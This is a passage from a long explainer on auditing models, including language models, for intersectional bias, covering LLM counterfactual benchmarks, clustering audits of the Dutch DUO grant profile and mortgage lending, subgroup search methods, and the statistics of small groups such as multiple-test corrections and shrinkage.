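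The study covered 18 models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2, and versions of BERT, Legal-BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa trained for four legal tasks. The hidden share ranged from 6.64% for RoBERTa to 38.46% for Legal-BERT, and all the models are now old. An auditor could run the same procedure on a current model but shouldn't assume that the hidden share would be close to 16.62%.

### Adding attributes to existing tests

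Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with ComFair, the benchmark that adds attributes to items from existing fairness tests. It contains 479,066 edited items, each paired with its original. Models have to recognise biased texts, choose between answers, continue a text and reply in a conversation. GPT-5.2 inserted the new words and screened the results. Experts checked a tenth of the remaining items and approved 93.5% of those they checked.

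In one item, a college counsellor advises a man and a woman, and the text makes clear that the woman wants to study mathematics. A model correctly answered that the woman wanted to major in a scientific field, but when the item was edited to describe both people as Asian, it wrongly chose the man. The researchers count this as a new error, and they call an error *masked* if the model gets the original item wrong and the edited one right. An auditor who tested only the combined attributes would miss a masked error, just as changing sex and age together fails to reveal that a model rejects younger women and older men.

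The rate of new errors is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. The rate of masked errors is the share of originally wrong answers that become right. These are the results for five of the ten models when they had to recognise bias in items about gender:

| Model | New errors, adding "White" | Masked errors, adding "White" | New errors, adding "Black" | Masked errors, adding "Black" |
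|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.7% | 20.3% | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.5% | 31.9% | 17.1% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.3% | 22.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An average can hide many of these changes. Adding "White" barely changed the F1 score of Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.560 to 0.562, although more than a fifth of the model's correct answers became wrong and more than a fifth of its wrong answers became right.

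The zeros for Qwen3-8B aren't necessarily a good sign. Its F1 score was 0.891 with or without the added words. A model that labeled every text biased would never change its answers, and it would have the same F1 score if about 80% of the texts were biased.

Models made far fewer new errors when choosing between answers. Nine of the ten had a new-error rate of at most 2.6% whichever race or gender the researchers added, while the rate for Llama 3.1 8B reached 10.7%. GPT-5-mini had a masked-error rate of 100% when the researchers added "White", but it had made very few errors that an edit could correct.

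These comparisons don't isolate the effect of combining attributes. They include a version of each item that mentions gender and one that mentions both gender and race, but none that mentions only race. A new error could therefore come from race itself. HInter avoids this problem because it tests each word separately.

Any extra word might also change a model's answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran five models on the task of choosing between answers, with "standing" inserted in place of "White" or "Black". On average, the F1 score rose by 0.102 with "Black" and 0.025 with "White", but fell by 0.008 with "standing". This suggests the models reacted to race and not just to an extra word. The effect of "Black" came almost entirely from GPT-5-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The two Qwen3 models hardly reacted.

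However, the check's figures don't fit the study's main results for this task. With "Black" added, GPT-5-mini gained 0.201 in the check but only 0.004 in the main results, where it started at 0.988 and could not have gained more than 0.012. The check may have used different items. It also used only one neutral word, so it is weak evidence about how the models respond to extra words in general.

When the models continued texts about gender, adding "White" raised the bias scores of all ten, while adding "Black" raised the scores of six and lowered those of the other four. GPT-5.2 assigned these scores. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of change in 35 of 40 comparisons, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed in 32.

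Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the models' rankings changed, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They report that adding more attributes made the rankings even less stable in several settings. But the scores for items about gender suggest that adding one word changes the rankings only moderately. With "Black" added, those scores give a correlation of about 0.92 for recognising bias and 0.83 for choosing between answers.

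Some changes in rank reflect tiny differences in score. DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner fell from fourth to eighth place at choosing between answers, although its F1 score dropped by only 0.012. Nine of the ten models scored above 0.9, so a small change could move a model several places. That fall in rank is therefore little reason to reject the model for this task.

The other models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all ten, and the rates varied so much between models that they are little help in predicting how a current model would behave.

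### Questions about people who differ in two ways

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, April 2026) tests GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with multiple-choice questions about two people. In one question, the narrator meets a Black man and a White woman, and the model must say which was trying to buy drugs. Unless the text gives the answer, the model should choose "can't answer".

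The researchers kept only questions in which the two people differed in both race and gender, or in both race and socioeconomic status. If a model wrongly accuses a Black man in a question that varies race and gender, the cause could be his race, his gender or the combination. The study therefore measures how models treat combinations, but can't show whether testing one attribute at a time would have led to a different conclusion. The original datasets contain thousands of questions in which the two people differ in only one way, and the researchers could have used these to make that comparison.

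When the text didn't give the answer, five of the models declined to choose a person for 82% to 91% of questions about race and status, and for at least 99% of those about race and gender. Llama 3 declined for only 46% and 24%, respectively.

When the text did give the answer, all six models were more accurate on questions about race and status if the answer matched a stereotype. For Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was 80% when it matched and 67% when it didn't. Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern for race and gender in five of the models. That finding may be a mistake, because in all six cases the figures listed for accuracy when the answer went against a stereotype are identical to those for a separate bias score.

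The choice of metric also had a large effect. The measure from Kearns and colleagues, which weights each group's difference by the group's size, never exceeded 0.03. *Differential fairness* takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates, whatever the groups' sizes. It ranged from 0.36 to 1.11 on questions about race and status that included the answer, which corresponds to ratios of about 1.4 to 3.

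The two measures gave opposite impressions of the same GPT-4o answers. On questions about race and gender that didn't give the answer, its size-weighted score was 0.00, but its differential fairness was unbounded, which happens when one group never receives a favourable answer and another sometimes does. Since GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, a handful of answers could have caused the unbounded result.

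All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Five of them declined to answer in most of the cases where they should have, and newer models may do so more consistently. That would be an improvement, but it would leave auditors with fewer answers to compare between groups.

Boufaied and colleagues also asked 448 of the questions 20 times each with identical wording. On average, Llama 3 gave its most common answer only 73% of the time, while the other models did so at least 96% of the time. An auditor who asked Llama 3 each question once before and once after an edit could mistake this variation for a reaction to race or gender. HInter and ComFair used settings that reduce randomness, but Zhang and colleagues ran each item only once and acknowledge that some variation may remain. Running the unedited text twice would show how much answers vary on their own. If 5% of answers change without an edit,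 then 6% changing after an edit is little evidence of bias.

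## Letting an algorithm find the groups

In nearly all the audits so far, a person decided which groups to compare. An algorithm can do this instead. One kind sorts people into clusters, which the auditor can compare without knowing anyone's sex or ethnicity. Another kind searches combinations of protected attributes and reports the group that fares worst. Either approach may find a group that nobody thought to check, but each has settings that can change the audit's conclusion.

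### A clustering tool and the Dutch student grant

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk profile to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming a grant meant for those living away from their parents. The profile was a simple set of rules that gave students points for their age and for how close they lived to their parents, then multiplied the points by a factor for their type of education.

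Leaving aside an adjustment for some students, a 21-year-old who lived three kilometres from home got 65 points. The profile multiplied this by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and by 0.8 for university, which gave totals of 78 and 52. Students with at least 60 points counted as high risk, so the profile flagged the vocational student but not the university student.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applied a clustering tool to the profile's results for 214,599 students in 2014. An earlier audit had found that the profile disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with a parent born there). The researchers could therefore check whether the tool identified the same group.

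The tool needs a table of people's characteristics, the model's decisions and a bias metric. Here the characteristics were education, age and distance from parents, and the metric was whether the profile classed a student as high risk. The tool then works as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the bias metric varies most.
3. Divide it into two groups of people with similar characteristics.
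4. Keep the division if both parts reach a minimum size and at least one part has an average at least as high as the whole cluster's.
5. Repeat until no cluster is left to try.

The bias metric determines which cluster the tool divides, but only the students' characteristics determine how the tool divides it. The tool builds two typical profiles and assigns each student to the one that matches more of their characteristics, so it doesn't search for the split with the largest difference in bias. The condition about averages in step 4 never rejects a division, because a cluster's average always lies between those of its two parts. In practice, the minimum cluster size determines when the tool stops. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students and chose the one that best separated the clusters on the bias metric.

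The researchers formed the clusters from 80% of the students and tested the differences on the remaining 20%, with a correction for testing several clusters. In simulations where the bias metric had the same average for everyone, the clusters still appeared to differ on the data used to form them, but not on new data.

### What the clusters revealed about migration background

The tool found three clusters:

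| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical education | University | Higher professional | Vocational |
| Typical distance from parents | Far | No strong pattern | Close |
| High risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

Among the held-out students, the profile classed 49.5% of cluster 3 as high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. Cluster 2 differed from the other students by only 2 percentage points, but even this difference was statistically significant because the test included 42,920 students.

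But this test was almost certain to find differences. The profile calculates risk from education, age and distance, and the tool grouped students by the same three characteristics. Different high-risk rates therefore show little more than that the profile responds to its inputs. Holstege and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations, where an ordinary test comparing a model's predictions across clusters often indicated bias even though the true outcomes didn't differ. They suggest comparing the result with results obtained after shuffling the true outcomes. This requires knowing the true outcomes, which for the student grant DUO knew for only 3,179 students whom its staff had reviewed.

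The evidence about migration background came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, not from the tool. The office supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each of the 160 combinations of education, age band and distance band. Each combination falls entirely within one cluster, so the researchers could average these shares to estimate each cluster's make-up.

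This pattern fits Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), which also reports that students from racialised groups and students in vocational education were more likely to be flagged. Without demographic data, however, an auditor would have learned only that the profile often flagged vocational students who lived near their parents. Someone who knew Dutch society might have suspected a link with migration background, but could not have confirmed it from the clusters.

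Cluster 3 is also a poor substitute for the group that suffered discrimination. The estimates imply that about 41,000 of the students had a non-European background. Only about 35% of them were in cluster 3, while half were in cluster 2, where the high-risk rate was slightly below average. Students with a non-European background were also a minority in cluster 3.

If students with and without a non-European background were equally likely to be flagged within each cluster, their overall high-risk rates would be about 28% and 18%, a gap of 10 points, compared with 47 points between clusters 1 and 3. The actual gap by background may be larger or smaller, since the two groups could also differ within clusters. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. If it had used cluster 3 to decide whom to compensate, it would have missed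 most of the students with a non-European background.

The demographic data also show why the characteristics need to be examined together. At any given distance, the profile gave younger students more points, and students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background. Judged by age alone, the profile might therefore seem to favour students with that background. But they were heavily over-represented among those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents, and the profile gave students in that age and distance group some of its highest scores.

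### Comparing races within financial clusters

Clusters can also be used to compare similar people, as departments were in the Berkeley analysis. In *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) grouped 99,524 Chicago-area mortgage applications into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan relative to property value, then compared approval rates by race within each cluster. These clusters are meant to hold finances roughly constant, rather than to identify groups that may be treated unfairly.

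These are the results for Black and white applicants in four of the clusters, with the rates for all applicants in the last row:

| Applicants | White approved | Black approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high debt relative to income | 23.2% | 15.1% | 0.651 |
| Small loans relative to property value | 79.7% | 55.2% | 0.693 |
| Highest income | 89.8% | 73.6% | 0.820 |
| Upper-middle income | 91.0% | 75.0% | 0.824 |
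| All applicants | 79.1% | 61.4% | 0.776 |

The fifth and largest cluster is missing from the study's list of the 15 lowest ratios, so its ratio for Black applicants must be at least 0.83. The ratio for Black applicants therefore falls below the four-fifths threshold overall and in two clusters, but meets it in the other three. It is lowest among applicants with very high debt, but the gap there is only 8 points because lenders rejected most of these applicants whatever their race. The largest gap, 24 points, is among applicants with small loans relative to the property's value.

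Rathod and colleagues also report an average ratio of 0.814 for race, which would pass. The average covers 25 comparisons, each between one racial group and white applicants in one cluster, and ten of them fail. All 25 are weighted equally, so a comparison covering 34 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants, of whom lenders approved two, counts as much as the one covering 2,372 Black applicants with very high debt. The average doesn't describe how lenders treated any particular group, and it can't be used to clear the lenders.

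The researchers argue that the applicants' finances, as measured by the four clustering features, can't explain the ratio of 0.693. But within that cluster, Black applicants may still have had higher debts or lower incomes than white applicants, and the study doesn't compare the two groups' debts or incomes. The researchers acknowledge that the data also lack credit scores, which lenders rely on heavily. The result is a good reason to examine these applications more closely, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to discrimination.

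### Why searching every combination is hard

If the data include protected attributes, an auditor can search directly for the combination with the worst result, but there may be too many combinations to check. A group's description can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible descriptions. A computer can check that many quickly, but thirty attributes give about 206 trillion.

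Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem. Suppose the auditor tries to predict a model's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the earlier cancellation table, the model selects 60% of black men and white women, and 40% of black women and white men. It selects half of all applicants, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time.

Now suppose the auditor predicts that the model selects every black man and rejects everyone else. This is right for 60% of black men and 53% of other applicants, or 55% overall. The improvement of 5 percentage points is exactly twice the group's size-weighted score, which is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. The same relationship holds for any group when the model selects half of all applicants. (For a group with a low selection rate, the auditor predicts rejection for its members and selection for everyone else.)

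Finding a group with an unusual selection rate is therefore equivalent to finding a rule that predicts better than chance. Learning theorists call the second task *weak agnostic learning*. "Agnostic" means that the learner doesn't assume any rule fits the data perfectly.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every case of this task in polynomial time, even when the groups are simple combinations such as "black women over 50". Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. Kearns and colleagues note that the number of records needed to estimate the scores grows only roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

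The proof concerns the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning methods often find good rules, and an auditor can use these methods to look for unfairly treated groups. The auditor can directly check the rate for any group a method finds, but a badly treated group may still exist even if the method finds none.

### What the newer methods guarantee

In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) narrow the search by asking the auditor to choose one protected class, such as black defendants. Their *conditional bias scan* looks for the subgroup of that class with the strongest evidence of bias, compared with similar people outside the class. For instance, it compares black men with men who aren't black. The scan estimates the results members of the class would have if membership made no difference, then scores subgroups by how far their actual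 results depart from this estimate.

The scan starts from a random subgroup and improves its description one attribute at a time. An attribute with ten values has 1,023 possible sets of values, but the scoring formula allows the scan to find the best set by checking only ten of them. The scan stops when changing any single attribute brings no improvement, then starts again from another random subgroup. Each step is provably the best available, but the final subgroup may not be the worst-treated one overall. More restarts reduce that risk but don't eliminate it.

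When Boxer and colleagues ran the scan on COMPAS, it singled out black men. Among men who did not reoffend, the software had labelled 44% of black men and 19% of others high risk. The result was statistically significant, but the test checked only whether race made any difference. Race already made a large difference when men and women were combined, with rates of 42% for black defendants and 20% for others. The test therefore doesn't establish that the disparity is larger for black men than for black women. Rahul and colleagues make the same objection to audits of language models that shuffle all identity labels to test a combination. These audits can show that identity matters, but they can't show that two attributes interact.

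The scan's result for age is a clearer case of hidden unfairness. Overall, COMPAS scores predicted reoffending about equally well for defendants under 25 and for older ones. But older men with at most five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and scores, so the scores overstated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's.

*Mixed-integer optimisation* can provide the guarantee that the bias scan lacks. It describes a group by yes-or-no choices about which attribute values to include. A solver then rules out large sets of descriptions at once by proving that none of them can score higher than the best group found so far. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* used this method on five sets of US census records from California, one of which had 12 protected attributes and about 56 million possible groups. For groups defined by combinations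 of attribute values, the solver proved that it had found the highest size-weighted score in each sample.

The study also searched a broader class of groups, in which each attribute adds or subtracts points and everyone above a threshold belongs. The solver reached its 10,000-second limit before proving that it had found the worst of these groups. Even so, it found notably more unfairness than GerryFair, the auditing program based on Kearns and colleagues' work. GerryFair could therefore pass a model that exceeds the auditor's limit on unfairness. When the solver does prove that a group is the worst, this applies only to the size-weighted score, so another group may have a lower selection rate.

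*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce the number of queries an outside auditor must send to a company's model. The auditor fixes the groups in advance. Each query contains one person from each group, and the company reveals only the differences between the model's decisions about them. The method keeps a list of possible patterns of differences and sends a query only if the patterns still on the list imply different answers.

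The auditor chooses the maximum share of queries for which the final pattern may be wrong, and the probability, such as 95%, that the pattern stays within that limit. If the pattern is wrong for at most 1% of queries, the estimated gap in selection rates is off by at most 2 percentage points, apart from sampling error. This guarantee holds only if the initial list includes the model's true pattern.

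The method can also show where a gap is concentrated. On COMPAS data, the estimated disparities were larger for people with several previous arrests. But the method doesn't search combinations of protected attributes for the worst-treated group, so an auditor who wanted to compare combinations would have to list them first. Ajarra and Basu tested the method with two groups on COMPAS and four on German Credit.

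### Where automatic grouping goes wrong

The number of clusters can change the size of a disparity. If the Dutch researchers had merged clusters 2 and 3, the combined high-risk rate would have been 26%, and the gap with cluster 1 would have fallen from 47 points to 23. The number of clusters also depends on who is in the data. In 2019, when far fewer students in higher education received the grant, the tool found only two clusters, with high-risk rates of 17% and 46%.

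In the mortgage study, two clusters separated the applicants most cleanly, with a score of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is best. Rathod and colleagues considered fewer than four clusters too coarse for an audit and chose five, which scored 0.42. That preference is reasonable, but they report approval rates by race only for five clusters, so readers can't tell whether the ratio of 0.693 would hold with a different number.

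The results of many clustering algorithms also depend on random starting points. Suppose applicants have part-time or full-time hours and short or long experience, with equal numbers in each of the four combinations. A model selects 60% of those with long experience and 30% of those with short experience, whatever their hours. If a clustering algorithm gives both characteristics equal weight, dividing the applicants by hours is as good as dividing them by experience. Depending on the starting point, the auditor gets either two clusters with selection rates of 45% or one with 60% and one with 30%. Repeating the clustering from many starting points would expose the problem, but it wouldn't settle which division to use.

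Comparing clusters can also miss discrimination completely. Suppose women make up half of every cluster, and the model selects 60% of men and 40% of women in each. Every cluster then has a selection rate of 50%, so the gap between clusters is 0. Clustering can reveal unfair treatment of a protected group only if that group is more common in some clusters than in others.

When clusters differ, someone still has to work out who is in them. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) looks for a way to split a dataset into two parts that a standard compression method reproduces with very unequal accuracy. It then needs a separate step to explain the split, because an unexplained numerical difference isn't yet a fairness concern in human terms. The Dutch clusters were easy to describe because they came from only three characteristics. A cluster based on hundreds of columns,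 or on a language model's internal representation of a text, may have no short description.

A cluster with a clear description may still match no protected group, like the long-unemployed people seeking part-time work among the twelve applicants at the start. People, not the algorithm, should decide whether treating them differently is unfair. In one example from OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a commission of six AI experts reviewed the results after the Dutch tool was used on a classifier that detects disinformation on Twitter.

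An algorithm with enough freedom can always find a badly treated group, because it can select exactly the people the model misclassified. The error rate for that group is 100%, so any imperfect model would fail an audit that allowed it. Kearns and colleagues use this example to explain why an audit can't demand fairness for every possible set of people. Only the model's mistakes define this group, so nobody could say which of next month's applicants belong to it.

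An auditor can guard against this by deciding beforehand which descriptions to allow, for example combinations of at most three attributes. The conditional bias scan can also subtract a penalty for each attribute value in a description, which discourages elaborate groups. The auditor should then test the group on people whose data the algorithm has not used. Even a provably worst group needs this check, because the proof covers only the people in the dataset. Models trained with the mixed-integer search to stay within a fairness limit met it on the training data but slightly exceeded it on new data.

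## Why small groups produce false alarms and missed harms

A group can have the worst selection rate by chance alone. This happens more often in joint audits because they divide the same people into more and smaller groups, and chance affects a small group's rate more than a large group's. Some reversals between separate and joint audits are therefore due only to sample size. Small samples can also cause an audit to miss a group that the model really does treat worse.

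### How a fair model fails a joint audit

Suppose a perfectly fair model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 50% chance of selection, whatever their group. The selection rate in any one group will still differ somewhat from 50%. For a group of *n* people and a true rate *p*, the usual measure of this variation is

standard deviation of the rate = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a group of 500, this is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.24, or 3.16 points, because both rates vary. The average distance of a normally distributed quantity from its mean is 0.80 standard deviations, so an audit of two groups of 500 would find a gap of about 2.5 points on average.

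Now suppose the auditor sorts the same applicants into twenty cells of 50. Each cell's rate has a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or 7.07 points, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. The highest and lowest of twenty draws from a normal distribution are, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above and below the mean. The expected gap is therefore 2 × 1.87 × 7.07, or about 26 points, with rates near 63.2% and 36.8%. These rates give an impact ratio of 0.58, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires, and fewer than one in a thousand such audits would pass.

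The same calculation for other numbers of groups gives:

| Groups | People in each | Expected gap | Typical lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.5 points | 0.95 |
| 5 | 200 | 8 points | 0.85 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 points | 0.73 |
| 20 | 50 | 26 points | 0.58 |
| 40 | 25 | 43 points | 0.40 |

An ordinary joint audit of 1,000 applicants, split into 40 groups by sex, race and age as in the earlier example, could find a gap of 43 points in a model that treats everyone alike.

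Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the gap, the ratio and other common summaries all overstate disparities on average. For the variance between groups, they derive the exact size of the error:

expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance

With the fair model, the first term on the right is zero, so all the observed variance is noise. An auditor can estimate the sampling variance from each group's rate and size and subtract it from the observed variance. Lum and colleagues did this for a model trained on the Adult census data. The usual measures indicated significant disparities between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

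The correction shows whether groups differ overall, so it can miss a single badly treated cell. If one of twenty 50-person cells has a true rate 15 percentage points below the others, that gap adds only about a fifth as much variance across cells as sampling noise does.

### A real shortfall that goes unnoticed

Suppose a model gives 970 applicants a 50% chance of selection but gives the other 30, all black women over 50, a 35% chance. The true impact ratio is 0.70.

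If there were no real difference, the difference between the two observed rates would have a standard deviation of √[0.25 × (1/30 + 1/970)], or 9.3 points. A test at the usual 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 × 9.3, or about 18 points, so it detects the shortfall only if the model selects at most 9 of the 30 women. At a true rate of 35%, this happens in 36% of audits, and the test misses the shortfall in the other 64%. When the test does detect the shortfall, chance has made it look larger than it is. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 95 women in the cell.

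Many auditors would never run this test, because they leave out small groups or combine them into "other", a category that may mix people whom the model treats very differently. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes how quickly groups shrink in a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients. The dataset has 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, but only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity, 8 have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25.

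Even a low minimum group size can exclude many groups. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran repeated audits on US census data and ignored groups with fewer than 25 test records, which left an average of 12.2 of the 18 possible combinations of race and sex. New York City's rules also let auditors exclude small groups. A minimum size prevents some false alarms, but if an auditor reports only the remaining groups, readers can't tell "no disparity" from "not tested".

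### Intervals and corrections for many tests

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate is. Suppose each of the twenty cells has 50 people, and the fair model selects 18 of them (36%) in the cell with the lowest selection rate. The 95% interval for that cell is 36% ± 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/50), or 23% to 49%. The interval excludes the true rate of 50%, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model disfavours this cell.

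The formula is valid only for a cell chosen in advance, but the auditor picked the lowest of twenty. Across twenty cells, the chance that at least one interval misses its cell's true rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing the highest cell against the lowest is misleading for the same reason. Their expected gap of 26 points gives a z of 2.6, which would be strong evidence of a difference if the auditor had chosen that pair beforehand.

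The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the rate for each cell is 0.25%, and the multiplier in the interval rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The interval for the lowest cell becomes 15% to 57%, which includes 50%.

This correction makes real shortfalls harder to detect. With it, the test detects the 15-point shortfall among the 30 women only if the model selects at most 6 of them, so the chance of detection falls from 36% to 6%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, used for the pymetrics positions, is less strict but still misses more real shortfalls than an uncorrected test.

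Auditors sometimes compute an interval for the gap itself by *bootstrapping*. They draw new samples from the audited records, with replacement, and recalculate the gap each time. Lum and colleagues found that the resulting intervals can miss the true disparity far more often than they should. Resampling adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. In the example with twenty cells, each rate's standard deviation rises from 7 to about 10 points, and the resampled gaps average about 37 points, compared with an original gap of about 26 and a true gap of 0. To correct this, Lum and colleagues subtract both rounds of noise from the variance between groups.

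### A test that adapts to group size

The standard interval also breaks down in very small cells. If a model rejects both members of a cell of two, the term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, and the formula treats the cell's rate as if it were known exactly. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that changes method according to the amount of data:

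1. Count the people selected and rejected in the group, and the people selected and rejected among everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the difference in selection rates and a standard interval around it.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian interval instead.
4. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

The Bayesian method in effect adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts, so no rate is exactly 0% or 100%. It then draws many sets of rates that are plausible given these counts, calculates the difference for each set and keeps the middle 95% of the differences.

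In the Adult dataset, one cell contained two people. The standard interval for the difference between this cell and everyone else ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which looks like precise evidence of a large disparity. Bootstrapping gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, so the data were compatible with a large disadvantage, a large advantage or no difference.

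Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how many members of a small group a model must reject before the test shows a disadvantage. If the model rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, and the model must reject all of them. The researchers call group sizes below this minimum the "no-power" zone, because the test can't detect even the most severe discrimination there.

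The researchers compared the new test with a fixed limit of 10 points, using 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test records. For one small group in COMPAS, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while the new test consistently found too little evidence. In a large group in Adult, the new test detected a disparity below 10 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, attributes both false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones to comparing a single figure with a fixed limit.

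The new test avoids false precision, but it can't make up for a lack of data. For the cell of 30 women, it reports a disadvantage only if 9 or fewer are selected. The ordinary test has the same threshold, so both miss the shortfall 64% of the time. In a very large group, the new test can report a disparity of one percentage point, which may have little practical importance. It also tests each group separately at the chosen false-alarm rate, so an auditor with many cells still has to correct for the number of tests.

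### Measuring the part of a gap beyond chance

A yes-or-no test gives the same result for a barely significant disparity and an enormous one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a score called *significant excess*, which also reflects the size of the disparity. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval from Ferrara and colleagues' test, or zero if the interval contains zero.

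Suppose a model selects 35% of a cell and 50% of 10,000 other people. The observed shortfall is always 15 points, but the score depends on how many people are in the cell:

| People in the cell | 95% interval for the shortfall | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6 to 36 points | 0 |
| 200 | 8 to 22 points | 8 points |
| 2,000 | 13 to 17 points | 13 points |

(These are standard intervals. The Bayesian interval for the cell of 20 also contains zero.)

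The score is useful when retraining a model to reduce disparities, because trying to remove gaps that are only noise can make the model's predictions worse. The researchers tested this on German Credit, with 32 groups that averaged 16 people each in the training data. When they trained a model to shrink mainly the gaps with strong statistical evidence, its log loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed at about 0.53. When they applied the same pressure to every gap regardless of the evidence, the loss rose to about 0.69, which is what a model would score if it gave every applicant a 50% chance of being a good risk.

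A group can score zero even if the model treats it unfairly. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go uncertified, and the training method then does little to reduce it. The cell of 20 in the table could have a true shortfall of 30 points and still score zero.

The overall score averages the excess over all groups, so a large excess in one group can be diluted by the others. If one cell scores 8 points and nineteen score zero, the average is 0.4. If the auditor instead divides everyone else into 199 cells that are too small to show any excess, the average drops to 0.04, although the model's decisions are the same. The paper applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests only when it counts violations, not to the intervals behind the score, so a fair model with many cells will often score slightly above zero.

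### Pulling small cells toward a prediction

Instead of judging each cell only on its own data, an auditor can use what the other cells reveal about sex, race and age. A *multilevel model* does this by first predicting a cell's rate from the overall mean and the separate effects of its attributes. It then moves from this prediction toward the observed rate:

estimate = prediction + w × (observed rate − prediction)

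The weight *w* depends on how much cells really depart from their predictions and how noisy the cell's own rate is:

w = variance of interactions / (variance of interactions + sampling variance)

Suppose the overall selection rate is 50%, and being a woman, being black and being over 50 lower it by 3, 2 and 1 points. The predicted rate for black women over 50 is then 44%, but the model selected only 9 of the 30 in the data, or 30%. If interactions have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 25 squared points. The sampling variance is 0.44 × 0.56/30, or about 82 squared points. The weight on the 14-point gap between the predicted and observed rates is therefore 25/(25 + 82), or 0.23, and the estimate is 44 − 0.23 × 14, or about 41%.

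This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, can change the audit's conclusion. Compared with a group selected at 50%, the raw rate gives a ratio of 0.60, which fails the four-fifths rule, while the adjusted estimate gives 0.81, which passes. With 300 women and the same raw rate, the weight would be 0.75 and the adjusted estimate 33%, so the cell would fail with or without shrinkage. For the fair model with twenty cells, a multilevel model would usually estimate the variance of interactions as close to zero and move every cell's estimated rate to about 50%.

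*Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* supports using shrinkage in small samples. This simulation study compared ways to estimate rates for 192 combinations of attributes. With 5,000 people, or about 26 per combination, calculating each combination's rate separately gave poor estimates. In small samples, a model with only the separate effects of the attributes beat most joint methods but not the multilevel model. In larger samples, nearly all the joint methods beat the model with separate effects.

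Herlihy and colleagues use a related form of regression that includes interactions but keeps them small unless the data support larger ones. They tested it on the diabetes records and on speech-recognition software, and found it considerably more accurate than calculating each cell's rate separately, especially for small groups.

Shrinkage also hides real harm when there is little data. If the true selection rate for the 30 women is 35%, the estimate averages 42%, so the 15-point shortfall looks like 8 points. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* warns that real interactions may not show up in small samples. It also describes a case in which the separate effects explain 383 of 384 cells well, but the remaining cell has a strong interaction. A summary of all the cells would obscure that exception, so the auditor also needs to look at the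 estimates for individual cells.

### Reruns and missing labels

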